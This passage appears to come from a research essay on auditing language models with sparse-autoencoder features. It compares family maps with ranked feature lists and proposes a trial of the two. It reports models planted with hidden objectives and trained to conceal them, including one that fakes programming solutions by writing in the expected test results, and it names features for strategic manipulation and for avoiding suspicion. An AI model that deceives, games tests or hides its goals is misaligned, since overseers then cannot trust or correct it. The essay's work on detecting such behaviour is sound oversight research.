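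An auditor can't search for a problem that nobody has named. A list of features active on chosen prompts can reveal it only if one of the prompts triggers it. If a behavior appears on 1% of ordinary prompts, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including one that triggers it. A family map doesn't depend on a triggering prompt, but the auditor has to recognize the problem from a family's name. A ranked list of features can do better than either if its score measures something suspicious, such as how far a feature is from the closest feature in comparable models.

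### What reading family names saves and hides

At five seconds per label, reading all 16,384 labels in a small dictionary would take about 23 hours, while reading the names of 300 families would take 25 minutes. But if each family has 40 features, the families cover only 12,000 features, and reading the other 4,384 labels would take another six hours. A strict clustering method saves much less time. HDBSCAN left more than 90% of the features in Gemma 2 2B without a family, and reading that many labels would take more than 20 hours.

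A summary of 40 members can also hide the one that matters. For example, a family named "computer security" might have features for passwords, firewalls and software updates. One member might respond to recipes for cooking with gas because of a clustering error. Another might respond to programs that switch off their own activity logs, which an auditor wants to know about.

The recipe feature would appear in the exception list in the family's record. At the rate EleutherAI reported for labeling and scoring, checking 12,000 members against their family summaries would cost about \$10. If each family has two exceptions on average, reading them would add 50 minutes.

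The exception list would miss the feature for switching off logs, because "computer security" describes it correctly. Catching it requires flagging the individual feature. A language model could compare every label with a written list of concerns and flag the matches. If 12 of the 12,000 features matter, and the model flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest, it would flag about 251 features, of which only about 11 matter. The table shows the total reading time.

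| What the auditor reads | Labels or names | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 16,384 | 23 hours |
| Family names | 300 | 25 minutes |
| Names and exceptions | 900 | 75 minutes |
| Names, exceptions and flagged members | 1,151 | 96 minutes |
| All of these and the features without a family | 5,535 | 7.7 hours |

Reading the flagged labels takes 21 minutes, but spending a minute on each flagged feature's texts takes over four hours. About one of the 12 important features would still go unflagged. The auditor could also use flagging on the features that have no family, instead of reading all their labels. This would add about 88 flags and take seven minutes rather than six hours.

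Flags don't require families, though, so an auditor could run them on the entire dictionary and read about 340 labels in under half an hour. This may be a better use of the time than reading family names when the auditor already knows what concern to look for. Flags for problems nobody has named have to use something other than a list of concerns, such as whether a feature has become more active since an earlier version of the model.

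### How auditors have used features

In an auditing game, teams investigate a model without knowing what its developers have planted in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored and to conceal that it does so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) lists behavioral tests, data analysis and SAEs among the tools used in this work.

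With only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The score also doesn't show how much SAE features contributed compared with the other tools, so it isn't evidence for or against examining features in families.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigates models instead, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used features to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often. The features did not prove this, and the agent went on to check it.

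Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, using two training methods, and trained each model in one of two ways not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

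The SAE tool collected the 50 most active features at every token of 50 general prompts. At 30 tokens per prompt, that would be 75,000 entries, so the team filtered them. A language model removed features for syntax and other low-level properties, then scored each token on whether its features had a common theme. The tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

This method groups features by token rather than by family, but it carries a similar risk. If one alarming feature is active on a token alongside unrelated ones, the filter may discard the token as noise. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for some of the planted behaviors.

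Across all the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and the SAE tool helped little. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which generated varied text openings for the model to continue. The SAE tool helped more with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. With three other tools, the agent found the same behavior in 14 or 15 runs. The team chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that features can provide a useful lead but not how often they do.

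Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. This time a relevant feature did appear. Its label concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and a family name such as "programming" would have been even less specific. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to find the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, because a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the investigation.

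Wu and Che gave auditors a better basis for ranking features. They trained one sparse dictionary, which they call a reference atlas, on four language models together. To examine a new model, they kept the atlas fixed and fitted only a new decoder $D$. They then trained a second SAE on what the atlas could not reconstruct:

$$r(x) = h(x) - D\,z_A(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the new model's activation and $z_A(x)$ contains the atlas's feature activations. Features of the second SAE describe parts of the new model that the atlas does not capture.

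They planted three odd objectives, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. In all six runs, three for each model, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in the second SAE. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder for a pair of models, and neither ranked it first. So an auditor who didn't know what problem to look for would have found it at the top of a list of single features, without a family map.

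However, the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. It left 31% to 53% unexplained even in the models Wu and Che had trained it on. A feature in the second SAE may therefore be an ordinary one that the atlas reconstructs badly.

In the same study, the second SAE revealed a cluster of features in the unmodified Qwen model for restrictions under emergency powers, suspension of news media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Changing the activations along this cluster steadily shifted how often the model refused political prompts and how often it framed answers in terms of law and order, but did not change the results for 100 prompts on other subjects. Wu and Che limit the finding to a comparison with the atlas's four models on the prompts they tested.

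Developers have also used features to audit their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes experiments with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations) as practical tools for investigating behavior. The card's summary does not distinguish single features from families.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview with a wide-ranging alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, describes an SAE for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The team used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered for a behavior. A common version of this score estimates how much feature $i$ contributes to an output $y$, such as the score of a particular next token:

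$$a_i = f_i(x)\,\big(\nabla_x y \cdot d_i\big)$$

A feature with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 along its decoder direction scores 2. Another with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.05 scores only 0.5, so the most active features aren't always the most important.

The summary names individual features, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This is closer to reading a ranked list of features for a chosen behavior than to browsing a map. A family called "wrongdoing" could contain all three, but an auditor would want to know which was active.

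In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The test concerned explaining behavior already observed, so it doesn't show whether such tools help discover new problems. The result suggests that a trial of family maps should include auditors with no access to features.

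### What people think of linked features

The most direct human evidence on grouping comes from images. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP representations of small image regions. They linked general features to specific ones with the weighted co-activation rule that the comparison of six kinds of SAE later adopted. Using regions instead of whole images kept "field" from becoming the parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields.

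They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs. For each feature, a worker saw the three images that activated it most strongly, with the active region highlighted. Five workers were to rate each pair from 1 ("not at all related") to 5 ("fully related"). Workers rated most of the linked pairs "mostly" or "fully" related.

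Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded workers who gave any random pair a score above 3, leaving 158 participants. This removed people who clicked at random and made the high ratings for linked pairs more credible. But it also guaranteed low ratings for random pairs, so the gap between the two kinds of pair is larger than it would be among all workers.

The direction of the links is less certain. A language model examined 1,000 pairs and found 727 in which both features had a consistent meaning. It identified a clear parent and child in 376 of those, and its direction matched the graph's in 300 of the 376 (80%). In the other 351, it couldn't determine which feature was more general or found no such relation.

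The workers judged whether two features were related, not whether a map helped them find anything. They saw pairs rather than whole families, so the ratings don't establish that all the children of one parent belong together. Human checks of this kind are best done on a sample. At the study's rates of 15 seconds and ten cents per answer, collecting five answers for each of 12,000 family members would take 250 hours and cost \$6,000.

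### Arguments for and against families

Supporters of families point first to the overview, which lists and searches can't provide, but an overview can narrow an investigation as well as guide it. In *AuditBench*, one tool gave the agent 50 summaries of test conversations with the target, written in advance by an automated auditor called Petri. The agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs with the summaries and 35.5% without them. With the summaries, it found one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often. Summaries of conversations aren't summaries of features, but an auditor who reads 300 family names could likewise do too little further testing.

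Families also collect related features that a search would miss. Suppose a search finds six of the ten features on a subject, and those six belong to a family of 40 that also contains three of the other four. Reading the family's remaining 34 labels takes under three minutes and brings the total to nine. For a single search, a list of each feature's nearest neighbors would do the same without dividing the whole dictionary. A family is more useful when several people need to refer to the same group or test it as a unit.

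A third argument is that families let an auditor change a whole concept at once. Wu and Che's political cluster is an example. In earlier tests on country facts, groups of features also changed a model's answers more reliably than single features. But O'Neill and colleagues found that editing search queries with families was about as accurate as editing them with single features. A group also makes a larger total change, so a fair test has to compare changes of the same size. Wu and Che's unchanged control prompts show that the effect was specific to a subject, but not that the cluster worked better than its strongest feature would have alone.

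A family that is good for browsing may be bad for steering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* recommends different measures for the two uses. For browsing, it matters most that features are interpretable and that children are more specific than their parents. For steering, it matters more that parents and children activate together, once the auditor has confirmed that their meanings fit.

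Opponents argue that families hide rare features, and the Mistral result supports this, since the planted objective appeared as one feature. Exception lists and flags partly address the problem. Giving the auditor a ranked list of single features beside the map addresses it more fully, because a feature's place on the list doesn't depend on whether it belongs to a family.

Another objection is that a map inherits the mistakes in its labels. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an informal post, reports that some automatic labels are wrong and others are correct but unreadable. An agent that could test its hypotheses only matched the scores of the standard automatic method, and human experts scored lower than both. Labeling single features more carefully therefore may not fix the problem.

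Lists and searches rely on the same labels, however, and families can sometimes improve them. Wittenmayer and colleagues noticed that a specific feature in their dictionary often encodes only what it adds to its parent. Its own decoder direction can therefore be a poor guide to its name. They add the directions of its parents before choosing the closest name $v$ from a large vocabulary:

$$\text{label}_j = \arg\max_v\ \cos\Big(d_j + \sum_{i \in \text{parents}(j)} d_i + b,\; T(v)\Big)$$

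Here $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the name and $b$ is the decoder's constant term. If one feature represents turtles and another represents only what distinguishes a leatherback from other turtles, their sum is closer to "leatherback turtle" than the second feature alone is. Names that people wrote for the features were much more similar to the chosen names than to random ones, although random names are a weak baseline.

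The last objection is that a family map can create false confidence. A map with 300 clear names looks complete even if thousands of features are missing from it, and an auditor who finds nothing alarming may conclude that the model is safe. Showing the number of features without a family, along with each name's scores, makes the gaps visible. People may still ignore them, and only a trial could show whether they do.

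### A trial of maps against lists

Neither Wittenmayer and colleagues nor the developers of Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer compared auditors who used a map with auditors who used a list. *AuditBench* compares many tools, but not family maps. A trial comparing maps with lists could adapt its method.

The organizers would plant a different problem in each of several models and leave some models unchanged. They would train an SAE on each modified model and confirm that its dictionary contains a feature related to the problem, because no display can reveal a missing feature. That feature should fit its family's name in some models, be an exception in others, and have no family in the rest, so that the results show where a map loses features.

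All auditors would have the same chat access and the same time, perhaps two hours. One group would have no access to features. The others would use the same features and labels in one of these forms:

- a ranked list with a label search and the features active on any prompt
- the same tools with a family map
- the same tools with a map of random families, matched in size and named by the same language model

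The random map is important because any division into 300 parts might encourage auditors to look more widely. If it works as well as the real map, the benefit doesn't come from the families' meaning.

The main outcomes are the share of auditors who identify the planted problem (the hit rate) and the number of false leads. The organizers should limit the number of guesses, since allowing ten would reward auditors for trying everything. Suppose map users find the problem half the time but report four false leads each, while list users find it 45% of the time and report one false lead each. If each false lead takes an hour to rule out, map users waste eight hours per problem found, and list users waste 2.2. In the unchanged models, every reported problem is a false lead unless the original model already had it.

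It would also help to record whether the relevant feature appeared on the auditor's screen, whether the auditor opened it, and whether it led to the right hypothesis. If map users see the feature more often but don't identify the problem more often, the families work and the names or the auditors' methods need improvement.

Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 35% to 50% would take about 170 independent investigations per group. At two hours each, human auditors would need 340 hours per group. AI agents could run the first version. Sheshadri and colleagues made 896 runs with each tool, but 16 runs on the same model are not 16 independent tests, so adding planted problems is better than adding runs. A smaller trial with people could then check whether they benefit from the same tools as the agents.

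The other two jobs need their own tests. For a known concern, auditors could spend 30 minutes finding as many features as possible from a set that experts had checked by hand. For a survey, they could spend the same time exploring a dictionary and then answer questions about it, such as whether it has more features for medicine or for law.
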